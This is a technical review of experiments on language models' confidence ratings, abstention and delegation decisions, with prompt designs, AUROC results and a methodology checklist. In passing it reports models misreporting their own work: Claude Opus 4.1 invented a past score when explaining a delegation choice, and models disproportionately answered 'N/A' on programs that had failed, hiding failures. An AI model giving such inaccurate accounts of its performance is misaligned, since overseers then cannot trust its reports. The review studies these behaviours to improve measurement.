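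Ackerman also recognised that answers might compete directly with the option to delegate. In a stricter version, the model first outputs only its decision to answer or delegate. If it chooses to answer, it sees the question again. The models that Ackerman selected for this test still generally succeeded, but the effect was smaller. Direct competition may therefore explain part of the result, but probably not all.

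### Why Ackerman calls the ability limited

A team should beat its better member if the model hands over the right questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member would have alone.

The models also relied on misleading cues when delegating. Of the question features that significantly predicted delegation, nearly 30% were associated with *higher* baseline accuracy. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, even though their accuracy on these questions was above average.

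Other failures had less to do with confidence. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering. When Claude Opus 4.1 was free to explain itself, it made up its past score. One reply gave the score as 11 correct answers out of 50 and others gave it as 32, although its record contained no marks.

When models answered during the game, their answer differed from their baseline answer nearly 30% of the time. This is a problem for any design that takes its answers from a separate run, including the one with option 5. When a model abstains, the answer it would have given may differ from the earlier one that the experimenter uses in its place.

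The newest models Ackerman tested date from August 2025, so these figures may understate what current models can do. The comparison between methods will probably stay accurate for longer. When Ackerman asked models, before they answered, how likely they were to get a question right, their ratings generally depended more on surface cues and less on entropy than their delegation choices did. This is a reason to suspect that verbal confidence reflects how hard a question looks, but ratings given after an answer could differ.

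In a version without a teammate, models gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and could pass. The results were broadly similar, but the decision to pass depended more on how many people the model thought would know the answer than the decision to delegate did.

### Abstaining first and guessing afterwards

In the first stage of *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model either answers the question with a confidence score or says "I don't know". If it abstains, it must then give its best guess and a confidence score for that guess, so every question ends up with an answer and a rating. The animal equivalent would be making a monkey take a test it had just declined. Hampton's forced tests come closest, but they were separate trials.

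The guess is necessary because a model can make fewer errors just by refusing more often. Zong and colleagues measure the share of potential errors that the model withheld and the share of potential correct answers that it kept. They add the two and subtract 1:

$$J = P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{right})$$

$J$ is 1 if the model withholds exactly its errors, and about 0 if it abstains at random, however often it does so.

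Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure facts with two prompts. One was a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and the other was their own longer prompt, which states payoffs and principles of honest assertion. With the plain instruction, the model answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong. With the longer prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. The plain instruction led to a lower error rate, but the forced guesses show that it also made the model withhold 53% of the answers it would have got right, compared with 19% for the longer prompt. $J$ was higher for the longer prompt, at 0.444 compared with 0.345.

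This order works well for judging an abstention policy, as Zong and colleagues wanted to do, but it is a poor way to find out what a confidence rating means. The ratings for kept answers come from a model that could have abstained instead, while the ratings for withheld answers come after the refusal. If the refusal is still visible in the conversation, it may lead the model to give its guess a low rating consistent with having said "I don't know." The rating would then predict the decision to abstain only because that decision had influenced it.

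### Answering first

In the June 2026 study, Kumaran avoids this by putting the decision last, so no mention of abstention could have influenced the rating. Every valid trial yields all three measurements, and the rating and the decision are about the same answer.

The closest animal experiments are the post-decision wagers. Kumaran presents the model task alongside the one in which rats waited for water, but the two differ in several ways:

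| | Rat waiting task | Answer-then-abstain experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Water for a correct choice; waiting costs time | None, and the user is fictitious |
| Learning the task | Practice, with water as feedback | Written instructions only |
| Decision | Graded: how long to wait | Binary: commit or abstain |
| Access to the choice | The rat is at the port it chose, but the odour is gone | The model re-reads the question, the options and its answer |
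| Role of opting out | It is the measure of confidence | It is the behaviour that a separate measure of confidence should predict |

The binary decision loses some information, since an answer the model barely commits to looks the same as one it is sure of. This loss matters less than it would for rats because the rating is already graded. An experimenter with access to token probabilities could also use the probabilities of A and B as a graded version of the decision.

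Collecting the rating after the answer may affect the rating. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compares confidence judgements before and after a task. ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Haiku were overconfident beforehand in every study that tested this. Anthropic's Sonnet was underconfident beforehand in both of its studies, but overconfident afterwards in one of them. A rating collected after the answer is the natural one to compare with a decision about that answer, but it can't be used as the model's prediction of how well it will do.

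### Deciding without a reward

Lak and colleagues could calculate how long an ideal rat should wait because waiting used up the rat's time. Nothing happens to a model that commits to a wrong answer, so there is no correct abstention rate to compare its own with. GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers when the prompt urged caution and 35% when it didn't. We can't judge whether either rate is too high or too low unless someone specifies the penalty for a wrong answer.

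The lack of a reward also weakens the contrast between reporting and betting. An animal's bet is hard to dismiss as a mere report because the animal gives something up to make it. In the model task, the rating is a few words of text and the decision is a single letter, and the model gives up nothing for either. If the two agree, that could be consistency between two statements rather than evidence that the rating guides behaviour.

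Adding payoffs to the prompt, as Zong and colleagues do, specifies what a sensible model should do. But nothing is at stake, because the model receives no points and its parameters don't change.

The model's decision to abstain is hypothetical, so it gains or loses nothing by it. This would seriously undermine a rat experiment, but it matters less here because a deployed chatbot that says "I don't know" doesn't gain or lose anything at that moment either. In both settings, the tendency to abstain comes from earlier training and the wording of the prompt. The hypothetical decision therefore resembles the real behaviour fairly closely, although a model might treat an obvious test differently from a real user's question.

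### Judging itself or judging a text

A rat waiting at a port still has whatever its brain retained from smelling the odour, whereas a model in the decision stage has only the prompt. The model can work through the question again and compare the result with the answer in the prompt, as it could with anyone's answer. Its decision might therefore depend on how plausible "3) Kazuo Tanaka" looks rather than on anything retained from choosing that answer.

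The model also rates its confidence after reading a quoted answer. In the June study, the prompts for labelled confidence and for the decision are identical up to the end of that answer. Language models process text from left to right, so a non-reasoning model's internal activity up to that point should be essentially the same in both calls. The token probabilities come from a different prompt, which contains no answer. This gives verbal confidence an advantage over token probabilities in predicting the decision, since the rating and the decision both follow from the same reading of the same text. Kumaran's claim that the two share an internal state is compatible with this, but that state could be an appraisal of a text.

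Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model treats its own answer like any other text by varying whose answer the prompt said it was. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published their preprint, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (2026). In the preprint, a model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then received advice from a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and made a final choice. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The conversation either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

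Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence, as measured by calibrated token probability, by 0.21 on average, even though its own earlier answer gave it no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. Psychologists call this *choice-supportive bias* in people, and *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues) investigates it in models that evaluate options.

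Three further experiments narrowed down the cause:

- **Copying.** The model had to say which of two numbers was even, and on some trials the experimenters replaced its answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it was wrong and 8.8% of the time when it was right, so it wasn't blindly repeating what it saw.
- **Facts in the prompt.** A visible answer might win because it is in the prompt, while the facts are only in the model's memory. The experimenters invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, but the bias was about as strong as before.
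- **Another model's name.** The experimenters told the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the bias had vanished.

The last result is the most informative for answer-then-abstain experiments. The model was more likely to keep an answer when the prompt said the model had given that answer.

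Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. By Bayes' theorem, an adviser who is right 60% of the time should overturn only answers that the model holds with less than 60% confidence. When such an adviser disagreed and Gemma's answer was hidden, Gemma switched more often than not at any confidence below 92%. Even an adviser who was right 50% of the time, no better than a coin flip, overturned most answers that Gemma held with less than 77% confidence. The June study's cautionary prompt, which warns that some questions have no correct answer, may have a similar effect and push the model towards abstaining. If so, the decision stage combines that push with an opposing one towards committing, from the words "Your previous answer".

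### Ownership without authorship

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides evidence that a model's preference for "its own" answer does not depend on recognising its work. The researchers gave six open-weight models a question and a proposed answer, placed the answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by an average of 0.16 to 0.27 depending on how they measured it. The effect varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B's confidence rose by 0.11 at most, while Qwen3 30B's rose by 0.46 when it rated answers in words.

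But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put forward all four options for each question in turn, so at least three were answers the model would not have picked. The extra confidence came from where the answer appeared rather than from who wrote it.

It is hard to say how much this affects the June study. Its prompts identify the answer as the model's own but quote it within the instructions, which is somewhere between the two placements that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared. A boost of the same size on every question would make the model commit more often without changing which answers it rates highest, so AUROC would stay the same. A boost that varies between questions could raise or lower AUROC.

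A direct test would show a model another model's answers under the heading "Your previous answer" and collect a rating and a decision for each. If the ratings predicted the decisions as well as they do for the model's own answers, the link between them would depend on the text of the answer and not on the process that produced it. The June study always showed the model its own answer. The change-of-mind study came closer, but it kept the answer the same and changed the name attached to it, and it measured switching rather than abstaining.

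### Knowing an answer without seeing it

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from its baseline test with its previous answer redacted. The prompt says that the answer was wrong, whether or not this is true, and tells the model to choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

Models change some answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier response "was lost in transmission". The score is the increase in the share of answers changed from the neutral version to the game, divided by the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, the increase is 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, so its score is 0.375.

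A model could raise this score without knowing its earlier answer, by guessing at random, choosing something implausible or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for each of these on multiple-choice questions:

- A random guesser would do no better than chance on the questions it had first got wrong.
- A model that chose implausible options would not favour the option it had ranked second in the baseline test.
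- A model that added noise would have higher entropy than before.

GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed more answers than in the neutral version and passed all three checks on both question sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with its reasoning mode off, did so only on GPQA.

Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Choosing at random from four options, without regard to the earlier answer, would change the answer 75% of the time. Every model changed its answers much less often than that.

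The models were also more likely to change answers they had given with low confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern in the change-of-mind study, where it makes sense to reconsider a doubtful answer. The pattern is odd in the Second Chance Game, because a model that avoids its earlier answer by predicting it should do best when that answer is easy to predict, which is when the model was most confident.

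Different models did well in Ackerman's two games, which suggests that sensing uncertainty and anticipating an answer are separate skills. A further complication is that when Grok 3 delegated a short-answer question, it sometimes also gave its own answer unprompted. On the SimpleQA questions, this often matched its baseline answer. Yet in the Second Chance Game on the same questions, Grok 3 changed its answers no more often than in the neutral version.

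## Writing the prompts and running the trials

An experimenter who adopts the answer-first design still has to choose the prompt wording, the confidence scale, the questions and the model's settings. The same model can withhold most of its answers with one prompt and a third with another, and an unsuitable scale can make nearly all the ratings identical. Kumaran's June 2026 protocol is a good starting point because it uses two scales and two decision prompts on the same questions.

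### The procedure

Kumaran first runs the model on separate questions from the same dataset, 1,000 for SimpleQA and 500 for each other dataset. The model answers these without rating its confidence or deciding whether to abstain. For multiple-choice questions, Kumaran uses the results to set the temperature for rescaling token probabilities, separately for each *cell* (a combination of model and dataset).

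The main run then has three steps:

1. The model answers a new question. A non-reasoning model outputs only the digit of an option. A reasoning model first thinks "step by step" and then gives its answer after a fixed marker.
2. In a separate call, the model rates its confidence in that answer. Non-reasoning models do this once with ten labels and once with a number from 0 to 100. Reasoning models use only the labels.
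3. In another call, which leaves out the rating, the model outputs A to commit or B to abstain. Non-reasoning models do this once with a cautionary prompt and once with a neutral one.

This comes to five calls per question for a non-reasoning model, or 10,000 for 2,000 questions.

Non-reasoning models use *greedy decoding*, which means they always output the most probable token. Reasoning models answer at a sampling temperature of 0.8, which makes their output partly random. They rate and decide at the provider's default setting. A reasoning model might therefore commit to an answer on one run and withhold the same answer on the next. Repeating the decision call a few times would show how often this happens.

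Kumaran always uses A for committing to an answer and B for abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues found in their March study that the order of the answer options affects a model's accuracy and confidence, so the order of A and B could matter too. Swapping the letters on half the questions would be a simple precaution.

### Models and questions

The four non-reasoning configurations are Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The four reasoning configurations are Gemini 3 Flash (a preview version), Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B, which can work in either mode. All these models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, so their abstention rates are a poor guide to how often a current model will abstain.

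| Dataset | Questions | Answer format | Trials per non-reasoning model | Trials per reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 4 options | 2,000 (Qwen: 500) | 500 (Gemini: 1,000) |
| MMLU-Pro | Science, technology and maths | 10 options | 500 | 496–500 |
| SuperGPQA-hard | Hard questions from many academic fields | 4–10 options | Not used | 485–500 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Very hard expert questions | Free text | Not used | 285–500 |

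For HLE, GPT-4o judged whether each free-text answer matched the reference answer, so its marking errors add some noise to the measure of correctness.

A dataset is useful only if the model gets a fair number of questions right and a fair number wrong. Gemini answered 94% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, which left about 30 errors. GPT-oss was right on only 7% of its 285 HLE trials, or about 20. An AUROC for correctness can't be precise with so few correct or incorrect answers, even if the total number of questions is large.

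SimpleQA was in the right range for non-reasoning models, which got between 54% and 65% of it right. But when they were wrong, they chose the most plausible wrong option 76–84% of the time. The absurd options therefore add little difficulty, and many of the questions are in effect a choice between two answers.

### Choosing a confidence scale

The prompt for Kumaran's ten labels lists the range of probabilities that each label covers, and the midpoints of these ranges serve as ratings from 0.05 to 0.95. The prompt for the 0–100 scale defines 0 as almost no chance of being correct, 70 as moderately confident and 100 as totally certain.

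Models use very little of the 0–100 scale, even though it looks more precise. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on it and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers exactly 100, and only 79% of those were correct.

Dai and Wang also tried coarser scales. Ratings from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers better than ratings from 0 to 100 for every model they tested, while a scale from 0 to 5 was the worst. Switching from the 0 to 100 scale to the 0 to 20 scale modestly raised their measure of metacognitive efficiency, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. This measure is a ratio, and they derive both its numerator and denominator from the confidence ratings, which is not the usual method, so the exact figures are less reliable than the consistent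 direction of the change.

Different scales can also rank the same answers differently. In Kumaran's data, the correlation between a model's labels and its numbers was between 0.36 and 0.51 on SimpleQA, and as low as 0.03 for Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, also found little agreement in five small Qwen 2.5 models, where the correlation between a 0–100 rating and a choice of five labels was 0.13. They had set 0.60 in advance as the minimum for treating two formats as measures of the same thing.

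They also let the models answer or pass, with a point for a correct answer and a loss of two for a wrong one. Of the 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions with these ratings. A model that was at least 90% sure should never pass under those rules, because answering would gain it at least 0.7 points on average.

A result from a single scale may therefore hold only for that scale. Kumaran's study is stronger for using two scales, although it used only one with the reasoning models.

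### Token probabilities in reasoning models

When a reasoning model gives its final answer, it is largely copying a conclusion from its written steps. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that the probabilities of the answer's tokens can be artificially high, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows the effect in models that handle both images and text. The researchers had a model reason and answer, then do both again with everything it had written still in its context. The first answer was meaningfully uncertain, but after a single round the probability of the answer was close to 100%.

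Kumaran works around this by reading the probabilities from a point just before the model reaches its answer. Once the model has finished, the experimenter sends the first 95% of its reasoning back in a new call and asks for its current answer. The probabilities of the options in that call are the confidence measure. The model's original answer stays the same.

This worked only partly. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, the average probability of the favourite option was already above 99% at the 95% mark. The small remaining differences were still of some use in predicting correctness for Gemini, whose AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.69, but Qwen's was only 0.56. Qwen's calibration also failed on MMLU-Pro, where its expected calibration error was 0.386 even after rescaling, compared with 0.029 for Gemini.

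On SuperGPQA-hard, by contrast, the models often hadn't settled on an option at the 95% mark, and Gemini's AUROC was about 0.52, close to chance. Kumaran therefore took the reading at the end of the reasoning for this dataset, which raised Gemini's AUROC to 0.58.

HLE has no options to compare, so Kumaran computed a single score from the log-probability of Gemini's written answer and converted it to a probability with *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to answers already marked right or wrong. Kimi and GPT-oss did not provide the necessary probabilities. Only 7 of the 16 reasoning cells have a token-based measure of confidence.

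Models also decide at different points in their reasoning, so a reading at a fixed percentage falls at a different stage of the decision in each. According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a single sentence usually takes a model from no clear preference to its final answer. That sentence often came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning in a version of Gemma 4, and 43–68% of the way through in GPT-oss-20B. For models like these, a reading at 95% comes long after the decision.

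It would be better to take readings at several points using the calibration questions, then fix one point for each model before the main run. Choosing the point with the best AUROC on the test questions would make token probability look more accurate than it is.

### How the decision prompt changes abstention

Both of Kumaran's decision prompts tell the model to choose whether to "output your answer to the user (A) or abstain (B)". The cautionary prompt adds a warning that "some questions have NO correct answer among the options". It also instructs the model to choose B if it doesn't see a clearly correct answer, because "It's better to be safe than sorry."

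The non-reasoning models abstained at these rates:

| Model | SimpleQA, cautionary | SimpleQA, neutral | MMLU-Pro, cautionary | MMLU-Pro, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 46% | 83% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15% | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 35% | 73% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 9% | 10% | 31% | 32% |

With the cautionary prompt, abstention ranged from 6% to 83%. Accuracy can't explain that range. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o abstained several times as often as either Gemma 4 or Qwen, although both were within a few points of its accuracy. The reasoning models, which saw only the cautionary prompt, abstained on 4% to 46% of questions.

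On SimpleQA, the extra wording doubled GPT-4o's abstention rate and more than quadrupled Gemma 4's, but Qwen's rate barely changed on either dataset. An abstention rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so "GPT-4o abstains on 72% of SimpleQA" means little without the prompt's wording.

GPT-4o withheld more answers with the cautionary prompt than with the neutral one, but it was hardly better at withholding wrong answers rather than right ones. With the cautionary prompt it withheld 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. With the neutral prompt it withheld 46% and 28%, a difference of 17 points. Across 2,000 questions, the cautionary prompt led it to withhold about 280 more wrong answers and about 470 more right ones.

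### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the question

The warning in the cautionary prompt is false. Kumaran built every SimpleQA item by adding three wrong options to a correct one, and Kumaran and colleagues, who used almost the same warning in March, state that all their questions were answerable. (The March version was a little weaker: some questions "may have" no correct answer.)

The warning gives the model a second reason to abstain. It might have low confidence that its answer is the best of the four, or low confidence that any of the four is right. On the question about the Frank Rosenblatt Award, a model could have the second reason without the first. A model that can recall that Michio Sugeno won should pick "Michael Sugeno" as the closest match. When it then reads that some questions have no correct option, it could reasonably treat this question as one of them and abstain.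 The experimenter would record that the model withheld a correct answer, even though it could recall who had won.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows that ordinary confidence measures do not distinguish the two kinds of doubt. Wagner gave five small models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and measured confidence from the token probabilities of their answers. On a standardised scale, Gemma 2's confidence averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions, so low confidence could indicate either a wrong answer or an unanswerable question.

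Telling models to look out for false assumptions can make them object to sound questions too. Wagner took 240 questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption, and told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions instead of answering. This instruction raised the share of false assumptions the model challenged from 0% to 74%, but the model also objected to 57% of the sound questions. Qwen 2.5 7B objected to sound questions slightly more often than to faulty ones. These are small models, and objecting isn't quite the same as abstaining, but Kumaran's warning could easily make models abstain on sound questions too.

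Models may also label a question unanswerable when they could have answered it. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false logic problems, and three models chose it 35% of the time on average. The models attributed at least 95% of these abstentions to the problem being unanswerable. When the researchers removed the option, the models got about 66% of the same problems right.

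Guessing would give 50%, so that figure is less damning than it sounds. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to only about a third of the problems. The extra option also had little effect on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to Kumaran's. But the study is a good reason not to settle the matter by asking a model why it abstained.

The confound matters because it affects the two confidence measures differently. Suppose a model assigns a 50% chance to none of the options being right, 45% to option 2 and 5% to the other options combined. A rating that matches these probabilities would be 45% for option 2. The token-based measure compares only the four options, so it gives option 2 a probability of 90%. The model then abstains, which is consistent with the low rating. But the dataset contains no faulty questions, so option 2 is very likely correct, as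 the token probability suggested.

Over many such trials, the rating would predict abstention well and correctness badly, even though it was a genuine estimate of correctness. Kumaran reports this pattern. The warning cannot be the whole cause, because the pattern also appears with the neutral prompt. But a model can treat a question as suspect without being warned, especially when the options contain mistakes like "Michael", so the neutral prompt only reduces this problem.

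One remedy is to make the warning true by removing the correct option from, say, a fifth of the questions, and to analyse those questions separately. If a model withholds its answers to these much more often than its wrong answers to the other questions, doubt about the question is affecting its decisions. A simpler remedy is to check every question for small errors in the correct option and use the neutral prompt for the main analysis.

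### Signs of a failed run

Some runs can't be used to answer the experiment's question, even though they produce a full set of numbers. The most obvious sign is that the model almost never abstains. Kumaran and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the March study because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Kumaran's June study kept several combinations of model and benchmark with similar rates, including Kimi on MMLU-Pro, at 3.7%.

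The number of abstentions is a better criterion than the percentage. Gemma 4's 3.3% on SimpleQA with the neutral prompt is 66 abstentions, which is enough for a rough estimate. Kimi's 3.7% is only 18, and the confidence interval for its abstention AUROC runs from 0.64 to 0.87. Estimates are also imprecise when a model abstains on nearly everything, because there are too few committed answers for comparison.

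If a prompt produces too few abstentions, the experimenter can reword it. In a later part of the March study, Kumaran and colleagues tested 20 paraphrases on Gemma 3 and kept the one that produced the most abstention when the instructions called for it. This is reasonable as long as the experimenter selects the prompt for its abstention rate, tests the candidates on separate questions and reports how many failed. Selecting the prompt under which confidence best predicts abstention would bias the experiment toward finding that relationship.

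Identical ratings are another sign that the rating scale has failed. On MMLU-Pro, 292 of Gemma 4's 296 valid numerical ratings (98.6%) were 100, though about 118 of those 296 answers were wrong. Even if all four lower ratings had gone to wrong answers, the AUROC for correctness would have been only 0.52, because nearly every comparison between a right and a wrong answer would still be a tie. An AUROC near 0.5 here is a result of the failed scale and is not evidence about whether Gemma 4 can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Kumaran rightly excludes this cell from the main tests of numerical confidence.

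Ghosh and colleagues decided in advance to exclude any cell with fewer than three distinct ratings. This is a useful minimum, but Gemma 4's four stray ratings could have been enough to meet it. Excluding cells where more than, say, 90% of ratings are identical would be safer.

Invalid outputs are the easiest failure to miss because researchers usually just drop them. Gemma 4 gave a valid numerical rating on only 296 of its 500 MMLU-Pro trials. It was right on 60% of those but on only about 34% of the rest, so dropping the trials without a valid rating removes a disproportionate number of errors and raises its accuracy from 49% to 60%. Gemma 3 failed to give a valid rating almost as often on the same dataset, but its accuracy was 29% with or without those trials, so dropping them seems harmless in this respect.

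*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The researchers asked models how confident they were that code they had written dealt with a particular statistical problem. The models replied "N/A" instead of giving a number for 306 of the 410 programs that failed to deal with it, but for only 104 of the 830 that succeeded. Discarding those replies would raise the apparent success rate from 67% to 87% and remove the clearest indication of which programs had failed.

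### Checklist

Before the main run:

- Choose questions of which the model gets at least a quarter right and a quarter wrong, and check that the correct option really is correct.
- Set aside separate questions for fitting the temperature, testing prompts and choosing where to read a reasoning model's probabilities.
- Use two confidence scales, one of them with about 10 to 20 steps.
- Use a neutral decision prompt for the main analysis. Include a warning about faulty questions only if some questions are faulty.
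- Swap the letters for committing and abstaining on half the questions.
- Write down the rules for excluding a cell.

After it:

- Count the abstentions and commitments in each cell, and treat a cell with fewer than about 50 of either as too small for a firm conclusion.
- Look at the distribution of ratings before computing any AUROC.
- Compare the accuracy and abstention rate of trials with invalid outputs with those of the rest.
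- Report the full wording of every prompt, including those that failed.

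## Comparing how well confidence predicts the decision and the truth

Each usable trial yields a confidence, a mark for correctness and a decision to commit or abstain. Kumaran measures how well confidence predicts each outcome with AUROC, then subtracts one score from the other:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

This difference is the *decision-truth gap*. The first term compares committed answers with withheld ones, and the second compares correct answers with wrong ones.

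In the earlier example with five answers, the AUROC was 1.0 for the decision and 0.83 for correctness, a gap of +0.17. The gap arises because the model commits to a wrong answer rated 0.7 and withholds a correct one rated 0.6, so the higher rating predicts the decision but not correctness. If the model had committed to exactly its three correct answers, both AUROCs would be 0.83 and the gap would be zero.

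Random ratings would also have a gap of about zero, because both scores would be near 0.5. So a small gap is a good sign only if the signal predicts both outcomes well.

### Why the comparison uses AUROC

Errors and abstentions can differ greatly in frequency. Gemma 4 got 51% of its MMLU-Pro questions wrong but withheld only 6% of its answers. Many measures of association depend on how common an outcome is, so they are unsuitable for comparing how well confidence predicts errors and abstentions.

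Suppose a model rates answers only "high" or "low", and gives "high" to 80% of the answers it commits to and 40% of those it withholds. The AUROC for predicting the decision from the rating is 0.70 however often the model abstains. But the correlation between rating and decision is 0.41 if the model withholds half its answers and 0.23 if it withholds 6%. An experimenter who used correlations could conclude that ratings predict correctness better than they predict decisions only because errors are more common than abstentions.

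Inflated ratings also don't lower AUROC, as long as their order is right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because verbal confidence is often on the wrong scale.

This protection from base rates is incomplete, because a model that abstains less may also abstain on different answers. The few it still withholds are probably those with the lowest confidence, and these abstentions are easier to predict. Suppose the model abstains whenever some internal quantity falls below a cutoff, and its ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with that quantity. If both are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.73 when the model withholds half its answers and 0.81 when it withholds 3%. Cells with very rare abstentions may have larger gaps for this reason alone.

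To find the margin of error, Kumaran draws 1,000 random samples from the trials with replacement and recalculates both AUROCs on each. Both AUROCs come from the same sample each time, so the interval applies to the difference between them.

### Results for non-reasoning models

On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's 0–100 confidence rating predicts whether it commits to or withholds an answer with an AUROC of 0.84, but predicts whether the answer is correct with an AUROC of only 0.60. This means a random committed answer has a higher rating than a random withheld one about 84% of the time, while a random correct answer has a higher rating than a random wrong one about 60% of the time.

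The table gives the results with the cautionary prompt. Each entry shows the AUROC for the decision, then the AUROC for correctness, then the gap in brackets.

| Dataset and model | Ten labels | 0–100 rating | Calibrated token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 | 0.79, 0.56 (+0.23) | 0.78, 0.55 (+0.23) | 0.77, 0.62 (+0.14) |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 | 0.80, 0.52 (+0.26) | 0.60, 0.51 (+0.10) | 0.62, 0.66 (−0.04) |
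| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.71, 0.58 (+0.12) | 0.84, 0.60 (+0.24) | 0.84, 0.74 (+0.10) |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 | 0.65, 0.55 (+0.10) | 0.88, 0.62 (+0.25) | 0.67, 0.73 (−0.06) |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 | 0.72, 0.61 (+0.12) | 0.46, 0.46 (−0.05) | 0.69, 0.66 (+0.02) |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 | 0.82, 0.61 (+0.18) | Unusable | 0.82, 0.79 (+0.02) |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.76, 0.62 (+0.14) | 0.75, 0.53 (+0.20) | 0.74, 0.73 (+0.02) |
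| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 | 0.69, 0.64 (+0.05) | 0.81, 0.66 (+0.14) | 0.67, 0.71 (−0.05) |

Some published gaps are up to 0.05 away from the difference between the published scores, apparently because the calculations vary slightly. The unusable cell is the one where Gemma 4 rated almost every answer 100.

The median gap is +0.13 for the labels, +0.20 for the 0–100 ratings and +0.02 for token probability. Verbal confidence gives weak results in two cases. Qwen's label gap on MMLU-Pro is small enough to be due to chance, and Gemma 3's 0–100 rating on MMLU-Pro predicts neither the decision nor the truth.

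The exceptions for token probability are more important. On SimpleQA, its gap is +0.14 in Gemma 3 and +0.10 in GPT-4o, both too large to be sampling error. Kumaran's text describes seven of the eight token-probability gaps as near zero or negative, but the published figures support only six. GPT-4o's token-probability gap is almost as large as its label gap, so a decision-truth gap is not unique to verbal confidence.

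GPT-4o's score for correctness is also in some doubt. The June paper reports an AUROC of 0.74 for the model's token probability on SimpleQA, while Kumaran and colleagues reported 0.90 in March for the same model, dataset and temperature. Different samples of questions could hardly explain such a large difference. If the March figure were right, GPT-4o's gap would be about −0.06, and only Gemma 3 would remain an exception.

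### Good at predicting decisions or bad at predicting truth

The labels have a larger gap than token probability mainly because they predict correctness less well. Averaging each column of the table gives the labels a mean AUROC of 0.59 for correctness, compared with 0.71 for token probability. For the decision, the means are nearly equal, at 0.74 for the labels and 0.73 for token probability.

The two signals' gaps therefore differ almost entirely because the signals differ in how well they predict correctness. Kumaran's finding that verbal confidence predicts commitment better than it predicts correctness is accurate, but with the cautionary prompt, verbal confidence generally doesn't predict commitment better than token probability does. To predict which answers GPT-4o will withhold on SimpleQA, an experimenter could use its 0–100 rating or its token probability equally well, and the labels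 would be worse than either.

The results for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA are different. Its labels predict the decision with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.62 for token probability, so they contain information about the decision that token probability lacks.

The size of the gap can't show what that information is. A gap can arise just because the model turns a graded estimate into a yes-or-no decision, even if the rating is only a poor estimate of correctness.

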